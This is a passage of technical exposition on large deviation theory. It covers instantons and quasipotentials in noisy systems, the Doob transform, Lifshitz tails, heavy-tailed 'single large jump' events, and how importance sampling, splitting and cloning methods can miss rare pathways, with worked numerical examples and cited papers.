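Physicists call this the Onsager-Machlup symmetry. It follows from detailed balance, which holds for systems in thermal equilibrium and means that any path is as likely as the same path run backwards. *Six out of equilibrium lectures* (2009) concludes that if one path dominates the way down, the reversed path must dominate the way up.

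With several valleys, the quasipotential also determines where the system spends its time. For two valleys, the logarithm of the ratio of these times is roughly the difference between the quasipotential barriers to leaving them, divided by ε. The system can spend more time in the valley where it recovers more slowly from small disturbances. In a model of plankton and their predators that Yan simulates, small disturbances die out twice as fast in one stable state as in the other, but the system spends about 64% of its time in the slower one. The noise in this simulation is too strong for the theory to apply closely. In another of Yan's examples, with three valleys on a circle, the system doesn't spend the most time in the valley that is hardest to leave, because that valley is also hard to reach.

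### Why the way out differs from the way back

Many systems are not in equilibrium, because something keeps driving them. Yan splits their drift into a part that runs down the quasipotential and a part F that circulates along its level curves:

b = −½∇V + F, with F at right angles to ∇V.

Relaxation follows this drift. The instanton follows +½∇V + F, so it reverses the downhill part and keeps the circulation, whereas running the relaxation backwards in time would reverse both.

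Suppose that a particle in the plane is subject to the linear pull −x from before and is also carried anticlockwise around the origin with angular speed ω. It returns to the centre in an anticlockwise spiral. The most likely path out to radius a is also an anticlockwise spiral, and its action is still a², because the circulation carries the particle around without any help from the noise. The time reversal of the return path is a clockwise spiral. For the particle to follow it, the noise would have to push against the circulation all the way, and the action would be (1 + ω²)a², which is twice the minimum when ω = 1.

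The Maier–Stein model, from *The Escape Problem for Irreversible Systems* and related papers, is a standard test case. It has two valleys, at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and a saddle between them at the origin. A parameter β adds a force that does not come from a potential but leaves these three points in place. On the straight line between the valleys, the motion is the same as in the double well, so the direct route to the saddle has action ½ for every β. Yan's computations show that it remains the least-action route up to β = 3. Beyond that, the instanton leaves the line, rejoins it at the saddle, and follows it into the other valley. The instanton in the opposite direction also leaves the line while climbing, so the two routes form a loop. For β between 0 and 3, the route is the same in both directions even though the system is out of equilibrium, so observing the same route both ways is not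 evidence of equilibrium.

The two directions can even involve different mechanisms. Yan also computes instantons for a model of self-propelled particles that separate into dense and dilute regions. In the transition from the uniform state to the separated one, the noise creates a small nucleus, which then grows by itself. In the reverse transition, the region splits into two parts, which drift apart and dissolve.

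Away from equilibrium, the quasipotential usually has no formula. *Bridging Freidlin-Wentzell large deviations theory and stochastic thermodynamics* (2024) calculates it step by step from the force that breaks detailed balance, using only the relaxation paths of the equilibrium system.

### Conditioning as an added force

The instanton describes the conditioned paths when the noise is weak. A construction by the mathematician Joseph Doob describes them exactly at any noise strength. Let h(x, t) be the probability that the event will happen, given that the system is at x at time t. Among the runs in which the event does happen, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of a small step from x to y by h(y)/h(x). For a short step this ratio is about exp[(y − x)·∇ln h], which is an exponential tilt like the one that loaded the coin. Since tilting only shifts the mean of a normal distribution, the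 conditioned process is

dX = [b(X) + ε∇ln h(X, t)] dt + √ε dW,

with the same noise as before and one additional force. This change from the original process to the conditioned one is the Doob transform. As with the fair die, the force is an effect of selection and does not act in the original system.

The new force has a factor ε in front, but it doesn't disappear when the noise is weak, because h falls as exp(−(remaining cost)/ε) and the ε cancels. This leaves the downhill slope of the remaining cost, which on the instanton equals the push θ. For the linear process with time s left before it must be at a, the force is (a − xe⁻ˢ)/sinh s. With a = 1 and one time unit left, the force is 0.74 at the instanton's position of 0.37, where the natural pull is −0.37, and 0.85 if the system is still at zero.

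Mamede and Coghi (2026), in *Rare events of small-noise Doob conditioned processes*, note that among all processes that meet the condition, the Doob transform has the smallest relative entropy with respect to the original one. The loaded coin and the loaded die followed from the same principle. *Conditioned Brownian motion and local equivalence of path ensembles* (2026) proves a long-time counterpart to Gibbs conditioning. There, a Brownian path is conditioned on an unusually low time average, which forces it to spend much of its time in a bounded region. Within any fixed window of time, the conditioned path converges to a process with a similar added force. The proof requires more precision than large deviation theory provides.

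Mamede and Coghi ask how much the conditioned paths differ from one another. The probability h is hard to calculate in most systems, so they work with the original process and impose the condition at its end. They then minimise the action together with a term that favours paths on which some quantity, such as the heat released, is higher or lower than usual.

The simplest example is Brownian motion that has to get from one point to another in a time T. The dominant path is a straight line. Among the paths that meet this condition, those with an unusually large area underneath follow a parabola. A second example is a simple model of a molecule that has to fold within a set time, with a saddle between its unfolded and folded states. Paths cross at the saddle if they release a typical amount of heat or less, and avoid it if they release more. The dominant pathway for a transition overall can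 therefore differ from the dominant pathway among its unusual cases. The heat in this example includes the effect of the added force, so it is not the heat that a molecule would release when folding by chance. The calculation gives only the leading exponent, not the prefactor.

### Lifshitz tails

Physicists arrived at the same kind of calculation by studying an electron in a solid with repulsive impurities at random positions, where the randomness is in space instead of time. In a perfect crystal, the electron's allowed energies have a sharp lower edge, which we can set to zero. Impurities push the energies up, so very few states remain just above the edge. I. M. Lifshitz calculated the number of these remaining states in the 1960s.

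An electron can have a low energy only if its wave spreads over a wide region, because confining a wave to a region of radius R gives it an energy proportional to 1/R². Impurities inside the region would raise the energy further, so the electron needs a large region that happens to contain none. For the electron to have an energy as low as E, the radius must be at least √(c/E), where c is a constant.

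Suppose that there are ρ impurities per unit volume, placed independently. A region of volume vRᵈ in d dimensions is then empty with probability exp(−ρvRᵈ). Putting in the radius gives

number of states below E ≈ exp(−ρ v (c/E)^(d/2)).

The exponent grows as E^(−d/2), or E^(−3/2) in three dimensions. If the impurities reduce the number of states at some energy by a factor of exp(−10), they reduce it by a factor of exp(−28) at half that energy.

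The most likely region is a ball, because a ball has the lowest energy for a given volume. In units where the electron's energy in an empty ball is π²/R², the exponent in three dimensions is 130ρE^(−3/2). An empty cube with the same electron energy has an exponent of 161ρE^(−3/2), which is 24% larger, so the cube is less likely. The ball is a dominant pathway in space, since nearly all states of very low energy are found in nearly spherical empty regions of the minimum size. *Impurity-induced states in conventional and unconventional superconductors* explains that physicists call such an arrangement the optimal fluctuation because it is the departure from uniformity that best produces the given energy.

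Varadhan and Monroe Donsker gave the proof in 1975. *A survey of rigorous results on random Schroedinger operators for amorphous solids* describes how it uses their large deviation theory for Brownian motion. The problem is linked to Brownian motion through a particle that dies when it touches an impurity. To survive for a long time t, the particle needs a region free of impurities and must stay inside it. A larger region is less likely to exist but easier to stay in, and the radius that gives the best chance of survival grows as t^(1/(d+2)) in d dimensions. The proved constant in the exponent of the survival probability is the one for a ball-shaped region.

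The exponent d/2 also depends on the impurities' repulsion having a short range. According to *Lifshits tails caused by anisotropic decay*, L. A. Pastur showed in 1977 that the exponent changes to d/(α − d) if the repulsion falls off slowly with distance r, as r^(−α) with α between d and d + 2. Distant impurities then repel the electron even in an empty region, and this raises its energy more than confining the wave does.

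### Random potentials without a lower edge

In 1966 Halperin and Lax, followed by Zittartz and Langer, treated a potential that fluctuates like Gaussian noise from point to point. Such a potential has wells of any depth, so an electron's energy can be far below zero. *Instanton Calculus of Lifshitz Tails* (Yaida, 2012) restates their method as a minimisation. A potential V has probability exp(−∫V²/2γ), where γ is the strength of the disorder, so the most probable V that can hold an electron at the energy −|E| is the one with the smallest ∫V².

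A well of depth |E| has to be about 1/√|E| wide, so the negative logarithm of its probability is proportional to |E|² × |E|^(−d/2), or |E|^(2−d/2). Above four dimensions this exponent is negative, so deeper, narrower wells are more probable, and the most probable well shrinks to the spacing of the atomic lattice. *Coexistence of localized and extended states in the Anderson model* (2023) finds the same shrinking in fewer dimensions when electrons can hop over long distances.

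In one dimension, the most probable well has an explicit formula. Deepening V at a point lowers the energy in proportion to the electron's probability of being there, so the most probable V is proportional to −ψ², where ψ is the electron's wave function. For the energy −k², the solution is V = −2k²/cosh²(kx), and its probability is proportional to exp(−8k³/(3γ)).

The same number comes out of an escape problem, as *Impurity models and products of random matrices* (2016) shows. Let z = ψ′/ψ be the relative slope of the wave function. Schrödinger's equation then becomes

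dz/dx = k² − z² + V.

This describes a noisy particle at z, with position x in place of time, drift k² − z² and noise V. The particle rests near z = k and occasionally escapes past z = −k, after which z runs off to minus infinity and ψ crosses zero. The number of zero crossings per unit length equals the number of states below −k², so counting states means calculating an escape rate. The barrier height is 4k³/3, and twice this divided by γ is 8k³/3γ. The noise along the instanton is −2k²/cosh²(kx), the same function as the optimal well. *Instanton calculation of the density of states of disordered Peierls chains* uses the same correspondence for another one-dimensional material.

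### The word "instanton" and the prefactor

The name "instanton" comes from field theory, where it means a solution of the classical equations in imaginary time that is concentrated around one instant and describes tunnelling. From the 1970s, physicists also wrote the probabilities of noisy systems as sums over all paths, each weighted by an exponential of its action. Grafke and Vanden-Eijnden trace the terms "action" and "instanton" in large deviation theory to this correspondence with field theory, since one path dominates the sum in both.

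The instanton determines the exponent, but the prefactor depends on how much room there is for nearby paths. To calculate it, we expand the action to second order around the instanton. The sum over nearby paths is then a Gaussian integral, and its value is one over the square root of a determinant. The determinant has infinitely many factors, because a path can vary in infinitely many ways. *Scalable Methods for Computing Sharp Extreme Event Probabilities in Infinite-Dimensional Stochastic Systems* (2023) notes that finding them one by one is usually not feasible. Fortunately, an ordinary differential equation along the instanton gives the same result. In one dimension it is a Riccati equation,

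dQ/dt = 1 + 2b′Q + b″θQ²,

which starts from Q = 0. The probability density of the endpoint is then approximately

(2πεQ)^(−1/2) exp(½ ∫ b″θQ dt) exp(−S/ε),

where the Q in front is its value at the end of the path.

For the linear process, b″ = 0 and Q rises to ½, so the density at a is exactly exp(−a²/ε)/√(πε). Multiplying it by ε/(2a) estimates the probability of being at a or above. With a = 1 and ε = 0.1, the estimate is 4.1 in a million, and the true value is 3.9 in a million. The exponential alone gives 45 in a million. *Gel'fand-Yaglom type equations for calculating fluctuations around Instantons in stochastic systems* (2021) derives the version for many dimensions, where Q is a matrix, and describes it as easy to evaluate numerically once the instanton is known.

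For escape from a one-dimensional valley, the prefactor has been in textbooks since the work of Eyring and Kramers in the first half of the twentieth century. The mean time to reach the neighbouring valley is

[2π/√(U″(bottom)|U″(top)|)] exp(2ΔU/ε),

where ΔU is the height of the barrier and U″ measures how sharply the potential curves. For the double well the prefactor is 4.4, so the mean time is about 660 time units at ε = 0.1, instead of the 150 that the exponential gives. Lifshitz tails took longer. Yaida reports that the literature still disagreed about the asymptotic formula for Gaussian disorder in 2012, and *Fluctuation corrections to Lifshitz tails in disordered systems* (2023) gives numerical values for the exact prefactor.

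Out of equilibrium, the prefactor need not be constant. Maier and Stein showed how it depends on the dynamics along the most probable escape path. According to *Nonreciprocal many-body physics* (2026), it can vary as a power of the noise strength, with an exponent that changes continuously with the model's parameters.

The Gaussian calculation also assumes that the instanton is isolated and that every small departure from it raises the action to second order. If there are several isolated instantons, *Computing rare events in Lévy-driven systems via optimal control* (2026) notes that we have to add up their contributions. In Maier and Stein's model, the assumption fails at β = 3, where curved routes are about to replace the straight one as the most likely. Bending the straight route slightly then doesn't raise the action to second order, so the Gaussian integral diverges. The escape rate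 depends on the noise strength in an anomalous way that we have to work out separately.

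## When no single pathway dominates

The path of least action dominates as the noise goes to zero. At the fixed noise strength of a real system, however, a pathway with slightly higher action can account for most of the probability if its prefactor is large enough.

### Cost against prefactor

Suppose that an event can happen by two pathways. One has cost 1.0 and prefactor 1, and the other has cost 1.2 and prefactor 50, so the probability of the event is

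P = exp(−1.0/ε) + 50 exp(−1.2/ε).

At ε = 0.1, the higher-action pathway has 87% of this probability. At ε = 0.02, the lower-action pathway has 99.8%. The two pathways are equally likely at ε = 0.2/ln 50, or about 0.051. Between ε = 0.1 and that point, the event's probability falls from about 3.5 in 10,000 to about 6 in a billion. Direct simulation would therefore show mostly the higher-action pathway, because the lower-action one becomes more likely only when the event is too rare to observe.

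The usual way to measure an action is to plot −ln P against 1/ε and take the slope. With two pathways, the slope at any noise strength is the average of their actions, weighted by each pathway's share of the probability. At ε = 0.1 the slope is 1.17, and it changes so slowly that the plot looks straight. Data from around that noise strength would therefore not show that the lower action is 1.0.

A prefactor of 50 is not extreme. When a particle escapes over a mountain pass, each direction across the pass contributes a factor of one over the square root of its curvature, because a flatter pass has room for more paths. A factor of 50 requires the curvature to be 2,500 times smaller if there is only one such direction, but only 2.2 times smaller in each direction if there are ten.

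### Exponentially many pathways

If the number of pathways itself grows exponentially, weaker noise no longer helps. Suppose that there are about exp(σ(a)/ε) pathways of cost a, each with probability exp(−a/ε). Together they contribute

exp(−[a − σ(a)]/ε),

so the group that dominates is the one with the smallest a − σ(a), the cost minus the logarithm of the number of pathways in units of 1/ε. Physicists would call this difference a free energy.

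For example, suppose one pathway has probability exp(−1.0/ε) and a group of exp(0.3/ε) other pathways each have probability exp(−1.2/ε). The group's total probability is exp(−0.9/ε). At ε = 0.1, the group has about 20 pathways and 73% of the event's probability. At ε = 0.02, it has 3.3 million pathways and 99.3% of the probability, although each is 22,000 times less likely than the single pathway. Blocking the single pathway at ε = 0.02 would therefore lower the event's probability by less than 1%.

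As with the sequences of the loaded coin, a coarser description can treat the whole group as a single way of reaching the event. If the members share nothing that such a description can capture, the exponent is still correct, but there is no dominant pathway.

### Ties and broken symmetry

When several configurations share the minimum of the rate function, large deviation theory implies only that the event happens near one of them. Deo (2026), in *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations*, proves that, given a very large financial loss, the underlying risks, suitably rescaled, lie close to a set of most likely configurations. Deo adds that this set is a single point if the rate function is strictly convex, but strict convexity doesn't guarantee a single point when the event isn't convex. Relative entropy is strictly convex, and the two-sided die event still had two closest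 distributions.

A tie can also appear partway along a range of events that are otherwise alike. Janas, Kamenev and Meerson (2016), in *Dynamical phase transition in large deviation statistics of the Kardar-Parisi-Zhang equation*, found one in a standard model of a growing surface. The height h(x, t) of the surface above a line obeys

∂h/∂t = ν ∂²h/∂x² + (λ/2)(∂h/∂x)² + √D ξ.

The first term smooths the surface, the second changes the growth rate wherever the surface slopes, and ξ is noise that is independent at every point and time. Janas and colleagues take λ to be negative, so sloping parts sink. The surface starts in the rough state it would reach after growing for a long time, with height zero at x = 0. The event is that the height at x = 0 is H after time T.

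When T is short, the noise is effectively weak, and the probability is about exp(−s/ε), with ε proportional to √T. The exponent s is the sum of the action of the noise during the growth, as in the previous section, and a term for the initial surface, ∫(∂h/∂x)² dx, which appears because the starting surface is random too. The optimal path therefore includes the most favourable starting surface.

The equation and the event are both unchanged when left and right are swapped. The optimal path is also symmetric for small H and for every positive H. Below a critical height of about −3.7, in units of ν/|λ|, the symmetric path is no longer optimal, and two asymmetric paths that are mirror images of each other replace it.

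Far below the critical height, these paths have a simple form. In one of them, the surface starts at height zero on the left of the origin and falls along a steep ramp to height H on the right. Since slopes sink, the ramp moves to the left, and at time T its foot reaches x = 0. Three quarters of the cost is in the initial surface, and the rest pays for a narrow pulse of noise that travels with the foot of the ramp. The total is

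s ≈ (4√2/3)|H|^(3/2),

with H in the same units. Every symmetric path that Janas and colleagues found costs twice as much. On the exponential scale, if the event happens by an asymmetric path with a probability of one in a million, it happens by a symmetric one with a probability of one in a trillion.

The change at the critical height resembles the way a magnet acquires a direction as it cools. Let Δ be the height difference between the far right and the far left of the surface. It is zero on the symmetric path, and below the critical height Janas and colleagues fit their numerical results with

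Δ² ≈ 10.6(|H| − 3.7) + 0.8(|H| − 3.7)².

One unit beyond the critical height, Δ is already about 3.4 or −3.4. At the critical height, the rate function and its slope are continuous, but its second derivative jumps. The transition is sharp only in the limit of short times. At a finite time, the distribution of Δ among surfaces with a given H is expected to change smoothly from one peak at zero to two peaks as H varies.

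The average of all these surfaces is symmetric, but far below the critical height hardly any individual surface looks like it. The search for the optimal path has a related weakness, because the algorithm finds only one of the two solutions. Here, reflecting it gives the other. In a system without symmetry, a second solution with a similar action could easily be missed.

*Exact short-time height distribution and dynamical phase transition* (2022) treats a related problem in which only the initial surface is random, and splits the minimisation into one problem for each side of the origin. Such a split can break the symmetry between the sides. Suppose the two sides must contribute a total Q, and a contribution q adds f(q) to the quantity being minimised. That quantity is then f(q) + f(Q − q), and its second derivative at equal shares is 2f″(Q/2). A small departure from equal shares raises it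 if f is convex at Q/2 but lowers it if f is concave there, in which case one side contributes more than the other.

### Heavy tails and the single large jump

The same calculation applies when many independent samples must together produce an excess. In the coin and die examples, the most likely way to do this was to share the excess evenly. But if the chance that a sample exceeds x is exp(−√x), a given sample exceeds 100 with probability exp(−10), whereas 100 given samples all exceed 1 with probability only exp(−100).

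A tail is heavy if it falls more slowly than any exponential. The distribution then can't be tilted upward, because the factor e^{kx} grows faster than the probability shrinks, making E(e^{kX}) infinite for every positive k. For averages above the mean, Cramér's formula gives I(s) = 0. This is correct, because the probability falls more slowly than exponentially in the number of samples, but it doesn't show how the event happens.

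Suppose the chance that an insurance claim exceeds x is 1/x³, for x of at least 1. The mean claim is 1.5, so 100 claims have an expected total of 150. For the average to reach 2.5, the total has to be 100 higher. A single claim of about 100 would be enough, and the chance that one of the 100 claims is this large is about 100 × 100⁻³, or 1 in 10,000. The chance that two claims are each at least 50 is about 3 in 10 million.

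This example still has a dominant pathway, which is one huge claim among otherwise ordinary ones. But if we also specify which claim was huge, there are 100 equally likely pathways. Gibbs conditioning also changes. With light tails, every sample in a rare run shows the effect of the condition, but here any ten of the 100 claims have about a 90% chance of all looking ordinary.

Wang and Samorodnitsky (2025), in *Clustering of large deviations events in heavy-tailed moving average processes*, call the two patterns the "conspiracy" and "catastrophe" principles. They study a series in which each observation is a weighted sum of independent noise terms from nearby times. The noise has power-law tails with a finite mean, and the weights have a finite sum, which keeps the memory short. The rare event is an unusual average over n successive observations. They prove that, given the event, exactly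 one noise term is of order n, and it is equally likely to be at any of the n positions. The probability of the event approaches n times the probability that one such term is large enough to cause it alone.

The difference also shows in how rare events cluster. If a single shock pushes a 100-day moving average above a high threshold, the average stays high for as long as the shock remains in the 100-day window. Wang and Samorodnitsky show that, with windows of n days, the event then occurs in close to n successive windows. With light tails, the number of such windows stays finite as n grows.

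Their theorem assumes that a single shock can cause the event. If the event requires two independent series to both have high averages, a single shock is not enough, and the most likely pathway has one shock in each series.

A single large excursion can also dominate when the noise is Gaussian. Nickelsen and Touchette (2022), in *Noise correction of large deviations with anomalous scaling*, average the third power of the previous section's linear process over a long time T. To make this average equal to a, the process could stay near a^(1/3) throughout, which has a negative log-probability proportional to T. It could also make one brief excursion to a height x. This adds about x³ to the time integral, so x must be of order (aT)^(1/3). The negative log-probability of reaching x is of order x², or about (aT)^(2/3), which grows more slowly than T.

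For a = 1 and T = 30, the steady path has an action of about 15, while their equation gives a burst with a peak of 2.4 and an action of 9.3. Increasing T eightfold multiplies the action of the steady path by eight and that of the burst by four. For the average of X or X², the exponent is proportional to T as usual. The least-action burst is in the middle of the interval, but bursts elsewhere have almost the same action unless they are close to the ends, so again the position is not sharply determined.

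### Restoring the instanton calculation

Heavy tails can make the instanton hard to compute even when it exists. Many numerical methods fix the value of θ at the end of the path and then compute the endpoint z. This works only if each endpoint has its own final θ. That value is the slope of the rate function I(z), so the slope must keep rising with z.

*Instantons for rare events in heavy-tailed distributions* (Alqahtani and Grafke, 2020) studies a one-dimensional system whose long-run distribution has a power-law tail and whose rate function is I(z) = ln(1 + z²). The slope of I is 2z/(1 + z²), which reaches its maximum of 1 at z = 1 and then falls, so it is 0.6 at both z = 1/3 and z = 3. A search with a push of 0.6 therefore finds the path to z = 1/3, and no push leads it to any point beyond z = 1.

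To fix this, they tilt by λF(z) instead of λz, where F is an increasing function that compresses the tail. The push at the end of the path is then λF′(z). For the power law they choose F(z) = ln ln z for z above 1. In this coordinate the rate function is convex, so each endpoint in the tail has its own λ, and the computed probabilities agree well with the exact ones. For tails of the form exp(−|z|/ε), a single logarithm is enough.

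The difficulty also arises without heavy tails. In a second example, the system sits in a banana-shaped valley, and the ordinary method can't reach the points on the inner side of the bend. Changing to coordinates that straighten the valley makes the rate function convex, so the method can reach those points.

Alqahtani and Grafke also calculate the chance of extreme power spikes at the end of an optical fibre. Light enters the fibre with Gaussian fluctuations, but in a long fibre it can gather into isolated pulses, which gives the output power a heavy-tailed distribution. For a 60-metre fibre, the new tilt extends the calculation to powers more than three times as high as the old method could reach.

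Choosing F requires knowing roughly how the tail behaves, and the new coordinate can slow the search in regions where the old one worked. Methods that fix the endpoint directly don't need the repair, although they are often less efficient. The repair also works only if the instanton dominates. It does in these systems because the noise is weak and Gaussian, and the original search had only failed to find it. The repair doesn't change how a rare event happens, so in the insurance example the large total still comes from one huge claim rather than many moderate ones.

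### Pathways that importance sampling misses

Importance sampling makes one pathway to the event common, and it can go wrong if there is another. Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, constructed cases with more than one pathway in which the proposal suggested by large deviation theory performs badly. As the event becomes rarer, the variance of the estimate falls more slowly than with plain sampling in some cases and grows in others, and in some it is infinite.

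Suppose the event is at least 70 or at most 25 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin. The large-deviation exponent is 8.23 for reaching 70 heads and 13.08 for reaching 25, so the natural choice under the theory is to simulate a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. With 1,000 runs, the estimate would be about 3.9 in 100,000, with an apparent standard error of 6%. This estimate is accurate because the low outcomes contribute only 0.7% of the event's probability.

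However, a run with 25 heads would have a weight of

0.5¹⁰⁰/(0.7²⁵ × 0.3⁷⁵) ≈ 10¹³.

Such a run would ruin the estimate, but with a 70% coin only about one run in 4 × 10¹⁹ has 25 heads or fewer. The true variance, which includes these runs, is more than 100 billion times the variance from tossing a fair coin, and it grows with the number of tosses. The variance calculated from the sample is small only because the sample contains no such runs.

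If the event is instead at least 70 or at most 30 heads, the missing outcomes account for half of the probability. The estimate is still about 3.9 in 100,000, with an apparent error of 6%, but the true value is now 7.9 in 100,000. More runs would reduce the apparent error without correcting the estimate.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2018), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, show that, under fairly general conditions, importance sampling needs about exp(D) samples, where D is the relative entropy of the target distribution with respect to the proposal. A 25% coin has a relative entropy of 0.43 nats per toss with respect to a 70% coin, or 43 nats over 100 tosses. Sampling with the 70% coin would therefore take around 10¹⁸ or 10¹⁹ runs to cover the low pathway adequately. The estimated error can be small even with far too few runs, which also matters for estimates of rare outputs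 from language models.

If we know both pathways, the simplest fix is to sample from a mixture. Before each run, we choose the 70% coin or the 25% coin with equal probability, and we compute the weight from the mixture. A run with 25 heads then has a weight of about 4 in a million instead of 10¹³. *Efficient importance sampling for Monte Carlo evaluation of exceedance probabilities* reports that Glasserman and Wang recommend such mixtures, following an earlier suggestion by Sadowsky and Bucklew.

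A proposal has to suit every part of the event, including the parts that contribute little probability. Guyader and Touchette (2020), in *Efficient large deviation estimation based on importance sampling*, make this precise by studying the joint large deviations of the observed quantity and the weight. Outcomes that are very rare under the proposal can make an estimator fail if their weights are large enough to offset their rarity.

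### Changing the proposal during the run

A mixture requires a list of pathways, and there is no general method for dividing an event into suitable parts. Dupuis and Wang (2005), in *Dynamic importance sampling for uniformly recurrent Markov chains*, instead update the tilt at every step. They find the most likely way to reach the event in the remaining time, given the run so far, and tilt towards it.

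For the event of at least 70 or at most 25 heads in 100 tosses, the first toss uses a coin with a 70% chance of heads. After j tosses with h heads, the high route needs at least 70 − h more heads from the remaining 100 − j tosses, and the low route allows at most 25 − h. Because heads and tails are equally likely under the original fair coin, the low route has the smaller large-deviation exponent once tails lead heads by more than five. For example, after ten tosses with only two heads, the exponents for the remaining tosses are 12.3 for the high route and 11.2 for the low one, so the next toss uses a coin with a 25.6% chance of heads.

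About one run in 370 makes this switch, and most of those finish with about 25 heads. A few thousand runs are therefore enough to include some from the low pathway. Their weights are also moderate, because the proposal made them more likely instead of less likely.

Dupuis and Wang tested the method on a system with two states, worth +1 and −1. From +1 the system stays or moves to −1 with equal probability, and from −1 it always returns to +1. The long-run average is 1/3, and the event is an average of at least 1/2 or at most 1/6 over 60 steps. Its probability is 3.27%, the sum of 2.44% for the high averages and 0.83% for the low ones. They ran each method four times, with 10,000 samples per run. The table gives the estimates and their apparent standard errors, in per cent.

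| Method | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 3.11 ± 0.17 | 3.20 ± 0.18 | 3.23 ± 0.18 | 3.09 ± 0.17 |
| Fixed tilt | 2.41 ± 0.04 | 2.48 ± 0.04 | 2.44 ± 0.04 | 16.71 ± 14.22 |
| Adaptive tilt | 3.17 ± 0.15 | 3.21 ± 0.13 | 3.35 ± 0.17 | 3.33 ± 0.18 |

The first three estimates with the fixed tilt have the smallest reported errors in the table, but they are wrong because they are close to 2.44%, the probability of the high averages alone. In the fourth, a single run reached a low average, and its weight accounts for more than 99% of the estimated second moment. Dupuis and Wang call such runs "rogue" trajectories. Someone who saw all four results would probably have thrown out the fourth, although it was the only one that showed that the others had missed the low averages.

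With 60 steps, the adaptive method is hardly better than plain sampling. With 240 steps, the event has a probability of 6.35 in a million, and plain sampling never found it in 10,000 attempts. The fixed tilt gave 6.01 in a million, and its 95% confidence interval, 5.74 to 6.28, still excludes the true value. The estimate's shortfall shrank from 13% at 120 steps to 9% at 180 and 5% at 240 because the more probable pathway increasingly dominates, but it was larger than the apparent error every time.

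The second moment of the weighted samples can't fall faster than the square of the event's probability. An estimator is asymptotically optimal if its second moment falls at that exponential rate. Dupuis and Wang prove that asymptotically optimal adaptive schemes exist for a broad class of Markov chains, including chains with finitely many states that can all be reached from one another. Asymptotic optimality ignores prefactors, so it doesn't guarantee a small error at a given number of steps.

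The adaptive tilt is closely related to the force in the Doob transform. When the noise is weak, that force is also the downhill slope of the remaining cost. Calculating this cost from every possible state can be as hard as the original problem. According to *Variational approach to rare event simulation using least-squares regression* (2019), Dupuis and Wang also proposed using approximate solutions of the equation for the remaining cost, including subsolutions, which satisfy the equation only as an inequality. For the coin, the remaining cost has a formula, and the calculation includes the low pathway because we included "at most 25 heads" in the definition of the event.

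## What simulations show

Simulations can be used to check whether the path of least action dominates at a given noise strength. Some methods search for this path. Others collect examples of the rare event without assuming that one path dominates, so their results can be used to test those of the first group.

### Searching for the path of least action

The minimum action method replaces a path with a list of positions at closely spaced times. If the two ends of the path are fixed, the action becomes an ordinary function of the positions in between:

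S ≈ ½ Σ |(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)/Δt − b(xᵢ)|² Δt.

The search starts from a guessed path, such as a straight line. It calculates how the action changes when each position on the path moves a little, shifts all the positions in the direction that lowers the action, and repeats until the action stops falling.

This is awkward for escapes from a valley, because the best path takes infinitely long to leave the stable point. The geometric version, which Grafke and Vanden-Eijnden simplify, therefore removes time from the problem. Since the best path moves at the speed of the drift everywhere, the push needed at each point depends only on the direction n of the path there, and the action is an integral along the curve:

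S = ∫ (|b| − b·n) dl.

Moving with the drift adds nothing to the action, and moving straight against it adds 2|b| per unit of length. The search now adjusts the shape of a curve using equally spaced points along it. For the double well from earlier, dividing the path between the valley and the barrier into ten equal pieces gives an action of 0.5025, compared with the exact value of 0.5.

For extreme events, such as a very strong vortex, we fix only one quantity at the final time and leave the rest of the state free. A common method solves the two instanton equations in turn: it runs the equation for the push backwards from the final time, uses the result to drive the system forwards, and repeats until both solutions stop changing.

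All of these searches can stop at a local minimum of the action, and a different first guess may lead to a path with lower action.

### Sampling the rare paths

For very rare events, direct simulation takes too long, so researchers use methods that spend more of the computing time on promising runs.

Transition path sampling starts from one path on which the event happens. In its simplest form for noisy systems, each move picks a random moment on the current path and draws new noise from that moment on. If the event still happens, the new path replaces the old one. Otherwise, the old path is counted again. For a run of 100 coin tosses with at least 70 heads, a move might keep the first 40 tosses and repeat the other 60. *Variational path sampling of rare dynamical events* (2025) gives the probability of a path as the probability of its starting point times the probability of the steps that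 follow. Drawing the new steps from their original probabilities therefore makes each path appear, in the long run, as often as its probability given the event.

Splitting methods need a score that measures how close a run has come to the event. After simulating N runs, the algorithm deletes the run with the lowest maximum score. It then copies a randomly chosen survivor up to the moment it first exceeded the deleted run's maximum score, and continues the copy with fresh noise. Each replacement multiplies the estimated probability by 1 − 1/N. With 100 runs, an event with a probability of one in a million takes about 1,375 replacements.

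*Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models* (Esclapez, Jacques-Dumas et al., 2026) summarises what has been proved about the error. The best score is the committor, the probability that the event will happen from the current state. It is also the function h in the Doob transform. With this score, the relative error is about √(ln(1/p)/N) for an event of probability p. In the example, that is 37%, and direct simulation would need about 7 million runs to match it. The estimate is correct on average with almost any score, but a bad score can give twice the variance of direct simulation.

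Cloning methods select runs at fixed times instead. *Rare event computation in deterministic chaotic systems using genealogical particle analysis* (Wouters and Bouchet, 2015) describes a version in which each run gets a weight exp[V(new state) − V(old state)], where V is larger for states closer to the event. The weight is the average number of copies that continue. With a weight of 2.3, two copies always continue and a third continues 30% of the time. The weights along a path multiply to exp[V(end) − V(start)], so the selection tilts the distribution of the final state exponentially. Dividing by this factor undoes the tilt. If the model is chaotic but has no noise, a copy would repeat its original exactly, so the algorithm has to disturb each copy slightly.

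Splitting and cloning add no force to the model, so each sampled path follows the original equations, apart from any such small disturbances. We can average the paths that reach the event and compare the result with the computed instanton. The spread of the paths also matters, because an average can hide two separate pathways, as in the two-sided die event.

### Steep gradients and strong vortices

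The Burgers equation is a one-dimensional model of a turbulent fluid:

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x = ν ∂²u/∂x² + φ.

Here u is the velocity, ν is the viscosity and φ is a random force. Fast fluid catches up with slower fluid ahead of it and forms steep fronts. In *Instanton filtering for the stochastic Burgers equation*, Grafke, Grauer and Schäfer (2012) simulated the equation directly about ten million times. They kept the runs whose strongest velocity gradient at the final time was close to a chosen value. Since a front can form anywhere, they shifted each one to put the front at x = 0 and averaged them.

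They did this at three viscosities, and the chosen gradient appeared in 10.5%, 0.41% and 0.052% of runs respectively. The average came closer to the instanton as the event became rarer, and it reproduced the gradient at the centre only when the event was rare. The averaged flow was weaker than the instanton away from the centre, and the whole structure didn't last quite as long. The average of the random force at the final time also matched the predicted push. These comparisons are between plotted curves, with no numerical measure of how far apart they are. Grafke and colleagues attribute the improvement to rarity alone, but the viscosity changed too, so these three cases can't separate the two effects.

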